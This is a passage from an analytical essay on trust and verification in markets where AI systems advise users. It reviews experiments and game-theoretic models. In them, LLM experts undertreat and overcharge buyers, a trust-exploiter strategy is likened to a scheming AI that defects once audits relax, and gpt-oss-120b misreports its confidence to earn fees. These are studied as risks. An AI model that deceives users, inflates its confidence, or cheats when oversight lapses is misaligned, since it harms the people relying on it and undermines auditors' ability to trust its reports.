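In Erlei's last experiment, human experts could let Claude choose their prices and treatments, and a large majority did. By contrast, *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) found that highly able experts were less likely than others to pay for a decision aid, because doing without one set them apart from weaker experts. All experts in Erlei's market were equally able, so they did not have this reason to avoid delegating to Claude.

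Each expert played under two conditions. In one, the only Claude on offer maximised the expert's own payoff. In the other, the expert could choose its objective, and this option raised the share who delegated by 6 to 9 percentage points. Self-interest and the total payoff were the most popular choices, and about 20% chose fairness, so a small majority of those who delegated chose an objective that counted the buyer's payoff too. Erlei then showed the objective to some of the 610 buyers and hid it from the rest. All of them knew which experts had delegated. With no rules, the results were as follows:

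| Claude's objective | Buyers who bought | Efficiency | Income per buyer | Income per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, shown | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always self-interest, shown | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always self-interest, hidden | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Showing buyers the chosen objective raised efficiency from 52% to 74%, which is more than human experts achieved on their own with no rules. The prices explain why hiding it removed the gain. The self-interested Claude charged 3 and 5, while the versions with fairness or total payoff as their objective charged 4 and 8. A buyer who sees only prices is likely to prefer 3 and 5, but that expert will undertreat and overcharge her, leaving her with nothing on average. At 4 and 8, with honest treatment and billing, she would earn 4. When the objective was hidden,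 53% of buyers chose a self-interested Claude and 20% chose one that maximised the total payoff. When it was visible, the shares were 11% and 58%. As in Akerlof's market for used cars, buyers who could not tell good offers from bad ones chose the good ones too rarely.

The two bottom rows show that higher participation is not always better for buyers. When all the AI experts were self-interested, disclosure hardly changed efficiency, but it reduced the share who bought from 70% to 56%, which raised buyers' average income from 1.2 (less than they would have earned by staying out) to 2.1.

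With no rules, experts earned the most, 1.9 each, when Claude was self-interested and buyers did not know it, so they would have reason to resist disclosure. Under verifiability, they instead earned more with a chosen and visible objective (1.5) than with hidden self-interest (0.9). Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference because the experts had to solve every problem anyway.

The objective in Erlei's market was a good guide to what the buyer would get, unlike the bare AI label in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. This was partly because Erlei guaranteed that the stated objective was the real one. In an ordinary market, a self-interested seller could also claim to care about the buyer, and buyers would soon learn to ignore such claims. Erlei acknowledges this and argues for transparency rules. The experts chose their objectives without knowing that buyers might see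 them, so the experiment does not show what they would choose if they knew. Even an accurately stated objective would not fully describe how the seller behaves. In the AI-only markets with verifiability, the version of Claude with a fairness objective undertreated about half of the buyers with big problems.

### The same market for 16 rounds

All of these markets lasted one round, so no expert could gain or lose a reputation. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the experiment with no human participants, using the November 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and experts.

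They began with single rounds, and this time some buyers traded without liability. With no rules, nearly all buyers bought from experts who maximised the total payoff and charged 2 and 6, the exact cost of the services, but none bought from other experts. Under verifiability, every buyer also accepted prices of 4 and 7 from experts with no stated objective. Those prices favour undertreatment, and these experts did intend to undertreat, which left the buyer with an average of 1. Under liability every buyer bought, as with Claude. The earlier absence of trade without liability was therefore partly specific to Claude, while the effect of liability held for both models.

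In the longer version, the same four experts and four buyers met for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, the experts' labels changed at random between rounds. In the other half they stayed the same, so a buyer could recognise an expert who had treated her badly, but she did not learn how he had treated anybody else. Erlei and Meub left liability out because it had already solved the problem in the one-round version, so the results cover only the other two rules.

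Backward induction gives little reason to expect reputation to matter when everybody knows which round is the last. An expert has no future business to lose in round 16, so he cheats. Buyers expect this however he behaves in round 15, so he cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found an exception for markets with competition and no rules. In the final rounds several experts offer the same price of 3, so a buyer loses nothing by returning to the one who treated her well earlier. The prospect of that business can, but need not, keep him honest in the first nine rounds, at a price of 5.

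Repeated rounds brought buyers into the market even with no rules and self-interested experts. Almost nobody bought in the first round, but prices fell quickly and nearly everybody bought from round 4 onwards. Letting buyers recognise individual experts had much less effect on the experts' honesty. The table shows how often buyers with a big problem received only the quick correction, and the first row gives the results for the students in 2011.

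| Experts | No rules, not recognisable | No rules, recognisable | Verifiability, not recognisable | Verifiability, recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

With no rules, reputation reduced undertreatment by 13 percentage points among GPT-5.1 experts without an objective but did not change it among the self-interested ones. With reputation, overcharging fell from 79% to 62% among the students and from 99% to 95% among self-interested GPT-5.1 experts, but rose from 62% to 100% among those without an objective and from 4% to 21% among those who cared about fairness. Under verifiability, reputation reduced undertreatment by 17 points among the students. The only change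 of more than a few points among the GPT-5.1 experts was an increase in undertreatment by those who maximised the total payoff. Erlei and Meub also recorded what experts planned to do with every buyer, including those who went elsewhere. By that measure, reputation made the self-interested experts and those without an objective slightly more honest under both rules.

The objective in the prompt had a far larger effect. Telling GPT-5.1 to care about fairness or the total payoff reduced undertreatment from nearly 100% to a few percent in most cases. But a company might not want to give up the profit. With no rules, experts told to maximise the total payoff lost about 1 per round. Under verifiability, experts told to care about fairness earned between 0.9 and 1.2 per round, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for self-interested ones, so a provider that cared only about profit would have had a reason to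 choose the fairness prompt.

### Why the income figures are hard to interpret

Erlei and Meub report that reputation had large effects on income, but not always in the same direction. With no rules, making experts recognisable lowered the market's income per round from 15.2 to 9.8 when the experts were self-interested, and raised it from 14.6 to 20.2 when they had no objective. Under verifiability, it raised income in both cases, from 9.9 to 12.6 and from 8.0 to 15.2 respectively.

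The last of these increases can't be due to reputation. In both versions of that market, at least 98% of buyers bought, and the experts undertreated at least 99% of big problems and never overtreated small ones. Prices only move money between buyers and experts. The remaining explanation is that fewer buyers had big problems in the version where they could recognise experts. The published averages imply that about 58% of buyers had a small problem in that version and about 40% in the other, although the design calls for half.

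The fall in income among self-interested experts with no rules seems to have the same cause. These experts undertreated every big problem in both versions, but about 69% of buyers had small problems in one version and 47% in the other. With 960 combinations of buyer and round in each version, independent draws would not produce such gaps by luck, so the 15 simulated markets may have shared some draws. The conduct in the table is therefore better evidence about reputation than the income figures are. The same problem affects the finding that verifiability sometimes reduced income.

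### Why being recognisable changed so little

A buyer whose big problem goes unsolved finds out, because she pays and gets nothing in return. She could then avoid that expert for the rest of the game. The GPT-5.1 buyers rarely did so and kept choosing experts with low prices even when they were losing money. Experts who had any buyers served between 2.5 and 4 on average, compared with about 1.5 in the experiment with students, so one cheap expert often took most of the market. Repetition deters cheating only if the expert loses more from lost business than he gains by cheating, and a later section works out this condition. In this market, experts who cheated lost very little business.

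This finding is about AI buyers as much as AI experts. Human buyers may be less forgiving. The students who played experts in 2011 undertreated less when buyers could recognise them, but with no rules even they left 64% of big problems unsolved. Overcharging is harder to punish because, when an expert solves the problem and bills for a full review, a buyer with no rules can't tell whether she had a big problem or he lied about a small one.

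Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a penalty that resembles legal liability more closely than Erlei's rule does. They simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and sellers could advertise low-quality goods as high-quality ones. When ratings were the only check on sellers, they exploited the rating system's weaknesses. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. Sellers could still lie, but lying about a product with a deposit could cost them more than it earned.

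The deposit works because buyers in that shop learn the true quality after the purchase and can prove it for a fixed fee. A tax client whose big problem remains unsolved could win a similar challenge, but one who was overcharged could do so only if somebody else established which problem she had.

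## How often users check, and what checking does to providers

The buyers in Erlei and Meub's market found out that an expert was bad only after losing money to him. A user can avoid that loss by checking an answer before acting on it, but checking takes time or money, so she will not check everything, and a provider that knows this may put less effort into its answers. Suppose the tenant from the first section can pay k to have a tenants' advice service confirm the chatbot's answer. If the answer is bad, she doesn't act on it and refuses to pay the provider, which then gets 0 instead of 3. The provider cannot see whether she will check.

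| What the user does | Payoffs if the provider honours (user, provider) | Payoffs if the provider exploits (user, provider) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not rely | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Relies without checking | 4, 2 | -6, 3 |
| Checks first | 4 - k, 2 | -k, 0 |

### One check in three

If the provider always did good work, the tenant would waste k every time she checked, but if she never checked, the provider would earn more by cutting corners. So while she keeps using the chatbot, neither side can always do the same thing. Game theorists look for a mixed equilibrium, in which she checks with some probability, the provider cuts corners with some probability, and neither can gain by changing its own probability.

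If a user checks a share c of answers, the provider earns 2 from good work and 3(1 - c) on average from bad work. These payoffs are equal at c = 1/3, so the provider would always cut corners if she checked less than that and never if she checked more.

Let b be the share of bad answers. Relying without checking brings her 4 - 10b on average, and checking first brings her 4(1 - b) - k. These are equal when

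b = k/6.

The 6 is the loss a check prevents. At k = 0.6, one answer in ten is bad and she earns 3 on average. At k = 1.2, one in five is bad and she earns 2. At k = 2.4, 40% are bad, so q falls to her threshold of 0.6 and she earns nothing. Above 2.4 she stops relying on the chatbot, because k is more than a check is worth to her at any share of bad answers she would tolerate. This limit is well below 4, the most she can gain from a good answer.

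Easy checking does not guarantee this outcome. If the user expects every answer to be bad, she stays away even at k = 0.6, and a provider without customers has no reason to improve. This is also an equilibrium, so a market that starts with a bad reputation may keep it.

### Why a larger penalty may only reduce checking

Suppose a new law fines the provider 2 whenever the tenant catches a bad answer. The provider now loses 5 instead of 3 by being caught, so she has to check only one answer in five to keep it indifferent. The share of bad answers is still k/6, because it depends on her payoffs, which the fine does not change. She still earns 3 at k = 0.6, and the provider still earns 2. The contract in the first section worked better because it penalised the provider every time it exploited her, whereas this fine applies only when she checks and leads her to check less often.

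Economists know this result from the inspection game, a model of police and potential offenders. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive the general version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. The equilibrium crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal, and the equilibrium inspection rate is the gain from crime divided by the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the game to an AI system that solves problems and a second one that audits it. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty on the solver leads to fewer audits but doesn't change how often the solver behaves well, because that depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

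In laboratory experiments, people follow about half of this prediction. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, inspectors do inspect less when penalties rise, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties also regain some effect when people copy their more successful peers instead of calculating. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that, in very large populations of such people, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles around the equilibrium. In small populations, chance eventually breaks the cycle, and crime is more likely to die out if the penalty is high. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also worked well in their simulations, and medium ones worked worst. The equilibrium alone is not enough to conclude that fines on AI providers are useless, but they work less directly than their size suggests.

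The tenant would do better if she could bind herself to check slightly more than a third of the answers. The provider would then always do good work, and at k = 0.6 the tenant would earn about 3.8 instead of 3. But that promise is hard to keep once every answer is good and each check seems a waste of 0.6. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers a customer who can commit in advance to payments but not to inspecting. Her random inspections are credible only if she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, as the tenant is at b = k/6. A company could bind itself by hiring somebody whose only job is to check AI outputs, but a private user has no comparable option.

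### Repeated use and the chance of discovery

Now suppose the user comes back with new questions and nobody knows which will be the last. She can punish the provider for a bad answer by leaving, so she no longer has to refuse payment. Let d be the probability that she detects a bad output, by checking it or by suffering the consequences, and suppose she then leaves for good. Let δ be the provider's discount factor, the weight it puts on income in the next round compared with income now. A low δ can mean that the provider is impatient or that the user is likely to leave anyway.

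Exploiting her once gains the provider 1. With probability d it then loses all later business, which is worth 2 per round, or 2δ/(1 - δ) in total. Honouring her reliance pays if

d × 2δ/(1 - δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d).

If δ is just the chance that she returns for another round, we can also use it to calculate how many rounds the relationship has to last on average, including the current one.

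| Chance of detecting a bad output (d) | Lowest δ at which honouring pays | Average number of rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | No finite number |

If the user never detects failures, repetition alone does not restore trust, because the provider gains 1 in every round and loses no business over its failures. The tenant who is wrongly told that she cannot leave her flat is in this position, however many questions she asks afterwards. The provider can also lower d without improving its work, by training the chatbot to say no whenever it is unsure.

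The user must actually leave for d to have its full effect. The GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's market rarely left, so the experts could act as if d were small.

Honest mistakes weaken the incentive further, because the user can't tell them from exploitation and leaves either way. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that honest work produces a bad answer three times in ten, while cutting corners always produces one. At d = 0.25, the lowest δ that keeps the provider honest rises from 0.67 to 0.78, because even an honest provider expects to lose the customer before long and so has less future business to protect.

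On the other hand, a long relationship needs very little checking. At δ = 0.9, or ten rounds on average, a detection rate of about one in eighteen is enough, compared with one in three when the user and provider meet only once. But the user again has to keep checking a provider that has never let her down.

Some people keep checking, but less often over time. In *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), 152 people played a trust game for twelve rounds with the same partner. In one version, first movers saw at once whether their partner had honoured their trust. In another they had to ask, for free, and in a third they had to pay a third of what they would gain from honoured trust. Second movers never learned whether their partner had checked. When checking was free, first movers checked every action. When it cost money, they checked about half, mostly in the early rounds and occasionally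 after that.

Trust was no lower when checking cost money, and the two players together earned as much as before, even after paying for the checks. But the second movers' share of the earnings rose, at least partly because only the first movers paid the fees. Goeschl and Jarke used human partners and a check that always revealed the truth, so the result is encouraging about people's willingness to check but is little evidence of how well they would check a chatbot.

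### Trust as checking less

Han and colleagues define trust as this pattern of checking closely at first and less closely later. Ferrario's account of trust is based on a similar idea.

Han and colleagues tested whether such a habit could survive among people who try to exploit it. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more instead of calculating an equilibrium. Their 100 simulated players met in pairs, and each pair played about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating took 1 point from a player and gave the partner 2. Some players always cooperated and others never did. Tit-for-tat players cooperated in the first round and then copied their partner's last move, so they had to check that move every round and lost points each time they did.

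Two other strategies involve trust. The trusting cooperator starts by playing tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber their defections by three, she cooperates every round and checks the partner's moves only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat. The trust exploiter cooperates until the partner stops checking every round, then always defects.

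Trusting cooperators were the most common type when a check cost up to about 0.3. At higher costs, players who never cooperated became the most common, though there was still more cooperation than there would have been without the trusting strategies. Trusting cooperators lost too much of their payoff if they kept checking too often, and attracted exploiters if they checked too rarely. When checks had a low cost and trusting players hardly ever made them, the population cooperated less than it would have with plain tit-for-tat.

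The stakes mattered too. With about 20 rounds and very high stakes, exploiters were by far the most common type, because a single betrayal after a few honest rounds gained them more than staying honest for the remaining rounds. This is a reason to be wary of relying on a chatbot for a house purchase just because it has been right about recipes. However, Han and colleagues gave the exploiters an advantage by letting them know exactly when their partner would start checking less often. A provider would have to learn this from its customers' behaviour, which it may well be able to do.

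*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to games with less temptation to defect and to players who sometimes defect by mistake. Without mistakes, trust raised cooperation mainly where the temptation was strong. It made little difference in the stag hunt, a game in which both players want to cooperate as long as the other does. Tit-for-tat players helped establish cooperation there, and after that, players who never checked did just as well without giving up any payoff to check.

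This changed when players made mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds after a single slip, while a trusting player often does not notice it. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped cooperation most when players slipped 2% to 3% of the time, and with mistakes it helped in the stag hunt too. Even an honest AI provider's system makes errors, so a user who leaves for good after one may lose a good provider. But overlooking an error is safe only when the error would do little harm, which is not the case for the patient on warfarin.

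Perret and colleagues also compare their trust exploiter with a scheming AI system, one that seems to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different goals once the developers stop watching closely. The cost of checking then corresponds to the cost of auditing the system. They suggest calibrating their model with data from experiments on AI oversight, which would be necessary before developers could use it to decide how often to audit.

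### Users and providers in "Trust or Check?"

In the prisoner's dilemma either player can exploit the other, but a user can hardly exploit the provider of a chatbot. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, therefore model users and providers as separate populations. Each provider sells either a safe system, which costs extra to make, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. A user and a provider meet for ten rounds, and the users follow one of five strategies:

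- A blind user always adopts the system and never checks.
- An abstainer never adopts it.
- A constant checker adopts it in the first round, checks every round, and continues only if the system was safe.
- A relaxing checker does the same until she has seen three safe rounds in a row. Then she keeps using the system and checks a quarter of the time.
- A resigned checker behaves like a constant checker until she has seen three unsafe rounds in a row. She then stays away and checks only a quarter of the time whether the system has improved.

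In the main simulations, a safe system is worth 4 per round to the user, and her custom is worth 4 to the provider. Safety costs the provider 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. An unsafe system costs the user 0.8 each time she uses it. With k as the cost of a check, the average payoffs per round are as follows:

| User | Her payoff, safe provider | Her payoff, unsafe provider | Safe provider's payoff | Unsafe provider's payoff |
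|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4 | -0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 - k | -0.08 - k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Relaxing checker | 4 - 0.475k | -0.08 - k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Resigned checker | 4 - k | -0.08 - 0.475k | 3.5 | 0.39 |

A user who checks uses an unsafe system in only one of ten rounds, so she loses 0.08 instead of 0.8, and the provider gets 0.39 instead of 3.9. She keeps checking after she stops using the system, in case the provider improves, and those checks still reduce her payoff. The 0.475 is the share of rounds in which she checks, assuming she always checks in three rounds and checks a quarter of the time in the other seven.

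Bashir and colleagues then asked which states of the two populations are stable, meaning that if a few users or providers try something else, the others have no reason to follow them. Among states in which all users behave alike and all providers behave alike, three can be stable:

| State | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, systems are unsafe | An unsafe system harms its users |
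| Everybody adopts blindly, systems are unsafe | Users gain something even from an unsafe system, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Everybody adopts blindly, systems are safe | The penalty exceeds the cost of safety |

The cost of checking does not appear in any of these conditions. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, users who never check can have safe systems indefinitely. If unsafe systems harm users and the penalty is high, both the good state and the state without adoption are stable, and checking can decide which one the market reaches. The result therefore need not contradict the paper's conclusion that users must remain able to check at least occasionally.

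Suppose the penalty is 1 and most users do not adopt. A safe provider pays 0.5 for safety whether or not it finds customers. If its customers never check, more than half of all users must adopt before safety is more profitable than cutting corners. If its customers always check, 14% of all users is enough, because they abandon its unsafe competitors. Constant checkers can therefore start a market with far fewer adopters than users who never check.

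### Why full trust undermines itself

The main simulations used a penalty of 0.1, far below the 0.5 cost of safety. Under the conditions above, only one of the three states is then stable, the one where nobody adopts, systems are unsafe, and both sides get nothing. Bashir and colleagues started with equal numbers of each type of user and provider and ran the model at three checking costs.

At a checking cost of 0.1, providers quickly became safe, and resigned checkers became the most common users. At 0.5, the market cycled. Blind users were often the most common type, providers switched from safe to unsafe, checkers then spread again, and providers became safe again. At 1, blind users spread first, providers became unsafe, and adoption collapsed permanently.

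The cycles follow from the payoffs. When all providers are safe, a blind user earns k more per round than a constant checker and 0.475k more than a relaxing one, so users who copy more successful users gradually stop checking. Safe providers earn more than unsafe ones until about 89% of adopters are blind. Beyond that point, unsafe providers earn more because they lose too little business to the remaining checkers. Not checking is sensible for each user while providers are safe, but when enough users stop, providers no longer have a reason to be safe.

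Whether the market recovers depends on how the cost of a check, k, compares with the harm. At k = 0.5, a constant checker who meets an unsafe provider loses 0.58, less than the 0.8 a blind user loses, so checking spreads again. At k = 1, the checker loses 1.08, more than the blind user. Users then do better by staying away, and providers without customers do better by avoiding the cost of safety.

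The same reasoning casts doubt on the good result at 0.1. Blind users there gain 0.1 more per round than the resigned checkers, a small advantage that never goes away. The safe phase at low cost is probably a long transition rather than an end state, as long as the penalty remains below the cost of safety.

The payoffs also allow a mixture like the tenant's equilibrium. At k = 0.1, nobody can gain by switching if 89% of users are blind, the other 11% are relaxing checkers, and 93% of providers are safe. At k = 0.5, in a similar mixture with resigned checkers, only about half the providers are safe. As in the tenant's game, fewer providers are safe when checking is more burdensome, even though the share of users who check stays the same. Bashir and colleagues exclude such mixtures from their list of possible equilibria, but their payoff table does not support the exclusion.

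In further simulations, users and providers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. They usually chose the strategy that had worked best for them but picked one at random 1% of the time. Providers now stayed largely safe at a checking cost of 1, and the market collapsed only at a cost of 2. When players chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of providers were safe even at a cost of 2. With faster learning and almost no random choices, the market again collapsed at a cost of 1.

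Random experimenting helps because it keeps some users checking even when checking is no longer worth the effort. Real users are surely more varied than modelled users who copy successful strategies, and some will check out of curiosity or professional habit. Their checks protect other users as long as enough people check and the provider can't tell who they are. Survey evidence in a later section gives some idea of how many users check.

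### Three doubtful assumptions

All of these evolutionary models assume that a check reveals the truth. Han and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote. In Bashir and colleagues' model, each provider is either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so a single check shows how it will behave in every round. This leaves out providers that behave well until users relax, which were the main threat to trusting players in the earlier models. The model therefore probably understates the risk of checking less once trust is established, if a provider can replace its AI model overnight.

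Checks on AI output often miss problems. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* gives the example of generated code, where further inspection may uncover security vulnerabilities. Suppose the tenant's advice service recognises only half of the bad answers. The provider is then indifferent only if the tenant checks two answers in three, and the share of bad answers doubles to k/3, where k is the cost of a check. At k = 0.6, one answer in five is bad, and she earns 2 instead of 3. She gives up on the chatbot once a check costs more than 1.2. If a check catches less than a third of the bad answers, even checking every answer would not deter the provider. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) reaches a similar result for government programmes. When inspections may be inconclusive, their power to discipline the official depends on how often they happen multiplied by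 the chance of a clear finding, and the inspector also bears the cost of the inconclusive ones.

The models also assume that people see who has done well and copy them, which is just as doubtful when users can't judge an output even afterwards. The tenant who wrongly stays in her flat doesn't notice the harm, so she believes that the chatbot helped her and may recommend it to her friends. The models' condition for everybody blindly adopting unsafe systems is that users gain something from them, but if people copy apparent success, it may be enough that users believe they gain. I consider this the most serious gap in the models, because it makes blind adoption, the state with the least warning, more likely than the stability conditions suggest.

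The penalty in *Trust or Check?* is also a fixed amount, which an unsafe provider pays whenever somebody uses its system, even if no user ever checks. In practice, many penalties begin with a complaint, and blind users don't complain about problems they haven't noticed. If the penalty depended on users' checks, a population of blind users would never trigger it, and their safe state would no longer be stable, however large the penalty was. To keep it stable, somebody else, such as the auditors discussed in a later section, would have to find the unsafe systems.

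## An AI system that reports its own confidence

If an AI system accurately reported how sure it was of each answer, a user who cannot check every answer could decide which ones to rely on and which to check. The system would need to be calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But a provider that earns money when the user relies on an answer also gains when its system sounds sure. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this conflict as a repeated game and tests how a language model plays it.

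### When a confident report is worth acting on

Suppose a freelance programmer receives a series of feature requests, each worth 10 to her if the feature works. If she writes the feature herself, it always works, but it takes effort she values at 4, so she nets 6. She can instead pay a coding agent 1 to write it. If the agent fails, she gets nothing and still pays the fee.

If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating brings her 10p - 1 on average, which is more than 6 when p is above 0.7. For a reward r, an effort e and a fee c, delegating is better if rp - c > r - e, which means

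p > 1 - (e - c)/r.

The agent succeeds at 90% of the requests that are easy for it and 30% of the hard ones. It knows which kind it has and reports either high or low confidence before the programmer decides whether to delegate. An honest agent always reports what it knows. A strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees, which it collects whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. She doesn't know whether her agent is honest or strategic. In the full model she is also unsure of its ability, the share of requests that are easy for it, but suppose for now that she knows this share is 60%.

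Delegating an easy request leaves her with 8 on average, a gain of 2 over doing the work herself. Delegating a hard one leaves her with 2, a loss of 4. By the rule L/(L + G), at least two thirds of the requests she delegates must be easy for her to avoid an average loss. Only 60% of all requests are easy, so without a report she would do all the work herself. If an agent honestly reported which requests were easy, she would delegate only those and gain 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per request on average.

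Now let h be the chance, in her estimation, that the agent is honest, and suppose that a strategic agent always reports high confidence. High reports then cover all the easy requests, which are 60% of the total, and the hard requests of strategic agents, which are 40% × (1 - h). At least two thirds of the high reports are about easy requests if

0.4(1 - h) ≤ 0.3, which means h ≥ 0.25.

She should therefore act on a high report only if she thinks the agent is at least 25% likely to be honest (h is at least 0.25). A more able agent needs less of a reputation for honesty. If only half of the requests were easy, she would need h to be at least 0.5, and if two thirds were easy, she could delegate everything and ignore the reports.

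### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener cannot verify them before acting. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk becomes less informative as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, until it contains no information. The programmer and a strategic agent disagree only about hard requests, which she would rather do herself.

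The game lasts two rounds. In the second, a strategic agent has no future delegation to lose, so if the user delegates only after a report of high confidence, the agent always reports high confidence.

If the programmer knew that a strategic agent would tell the truth in the first round to protect its reputation, she would take every high report as proof that the request was easy. Since the agent fails at one easy request in ten, she would blame a failure on bad luck and think no worse of the agent. It could therefore claim high confidence on a hard request, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed. The agent would then have no reason to be honest, much as the provider in *Trust or Check?* had no reason to be safe once users stopped checking.

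This argument depends on how the programmer responds to failure. In Arghal and colleagues' model, she acts only on her current beliefs about the agent, so she cannot threaten to leave after a failure that she regards as bad luck. That threat kept the provider honest in the repeated game of the previous section, although it could also make the user lose a good provider after an honest mistake.

A low report can also serve the agent's interests. If the programmer does the work herself, she never learns whether the agent would have failed, so it can hide a weakness by talking her out of delegating. A strategic agent could even report low confidence on an easy request, but in equilibrium this can happen only if she thinks that honest agents are a minority. Otherwise a low report could not look like the better sign, because honest agents report high confidence on every easy request.

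### How many failures a reputation survives

An agent bluffs when it reports high confidence on a hard request. If the programmer expects strategic agents to bluff on every hard request, one failure after a high-confidence report divides the odds that the agent is honest by almost six. An honest agent reports high confidence and then fails on 6% of all requests (60% × 10%), while a strategic agent does so on 34%, because it also fails at 70% of the hard ones. A success after a high-confidence report also lowers the odds slightly, because strategic agents report high confidence more often.

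She will delegate in the second round only if she still gives honesty a 25% chance. This creates three kinds of reputation, which Arghal and colleagues call exposed, fragile and robust. In the example, they look like this:

| Her initial belief that the agent is honest | Reputation | Her trust after acting on a high report | When it pays to bluff every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 29% | Exposed | Lost whatever the outcome | If this fee counts for more than the next one |
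| 29% to 65% | Fragile | Lost after a failure, kept after a success | If this fee counts for more than 0.7 of the next one |
| Above 65% | Robust | Kept even after a failure | Always |

The 0.7 is the chance that a bluff fails. If an agent with a fragile reputation reports low confidence, it gives up this fee but is certain to get the next one, because the user expects only honest agents to report low confidence. If it bluffs, it gets this fee and has a 30% chance of getting the next.

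A more patient agent with a fragile reputation still bluffs on some hard requests. If the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest, it bluffs on 43% of them, the rate at which one failure leaves her indifferent between delegating and doing the work herself. At 40% it bluffs on 21%, and at 30% on 6%, so in this example more trust leads to more bluffing. Making the agent even more patient does not change these rates. It only makes the user forgive failures more often, just as a larger fine in the tenant's game only reduced checking.

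These figures assume that she knows the agent's ability. When she doesn't, a success also raises her opinion of its ability, which can make up for the doubt about its honesty. Exposed reputations are then rare, and none of the 25 combinations of beliefs in the experiment below was exposed.

"Robust" means only that trust survives one failure, because the game ends after the second round. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent the rest of a longer relationship. But if the programmer began 90% sure that the agent was honest and expected strategic agents to bluff every time, one failed high report would lower her confidence to 61% and a second would lower it to 22%, too low for her to delegate again. An agent that expected hundreds of requests would have more reason to bluff less often than an agent in the two-round game. So the prediction that a well-trusted agent bluffs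 every time probably doesn't hold in long relationships.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, play the agent. In the prompt, they told the model that it was strategic and highly able, that a strategic agent's report did not have to be true, and that it would earn 0.10 whenever the user delegated. They also gave it its true chance of success on each task, either 0.85 or 0.15, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight of the first fee, and collected almost 4,000 reports.

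The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It bluffed often, but less than the theory predicts. When the first fee counted for so much that the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, the model bluffed 72% of the time.

The model's forecasts explain much of the difference. When prompted, it estimated what it would earn from each report. On average, its estimates implied a 68% chance that the user would accept a high report in situations where she was certain to accept it. It also expected less than half of the second fee when its reputation was robust and the fee was guaranteed. It nearly always chose the report with the higher payoff under these forecasts, so a model that predicted the user better might bluff more.

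The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across the five versions for which Arghal and colleagues report a rate, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks. The rate was lowest with the main version, which made the model work out the payoffs of both reports before choosing one.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge how likely it was to answer correctly. It answered each multiple-choice mathematics question twice, once when asked directly and once as part of the game. The table covers 1,088 such pairs of answers.

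| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.9 or more | 87% | 74% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but higher stated confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from a fall in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The fourth row is clearer evidence that the model's reports changed, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well in the game. More than half of the confidence levels it reported in the game were exactly 1.

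In both experiments, the prompt gave the model a motive to exaggerate. Most chatbots do not earn a fee each time somebody accepts an answer, and their instructions do not describe them as strategic. The 56% shows what one model did when it had a reason and permission to exaggerate, so it is weak evidence of how often the same model exaggerates in ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues argue that such a motive can arise unintentionally, because other researchers have found that training on human feedback can make models flatter and deceive, but their own experiment does not test this. Their results apply more directly to a provider that deliberately writes a similar prompt, which its users would never see.

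### What a sceptical user can recover

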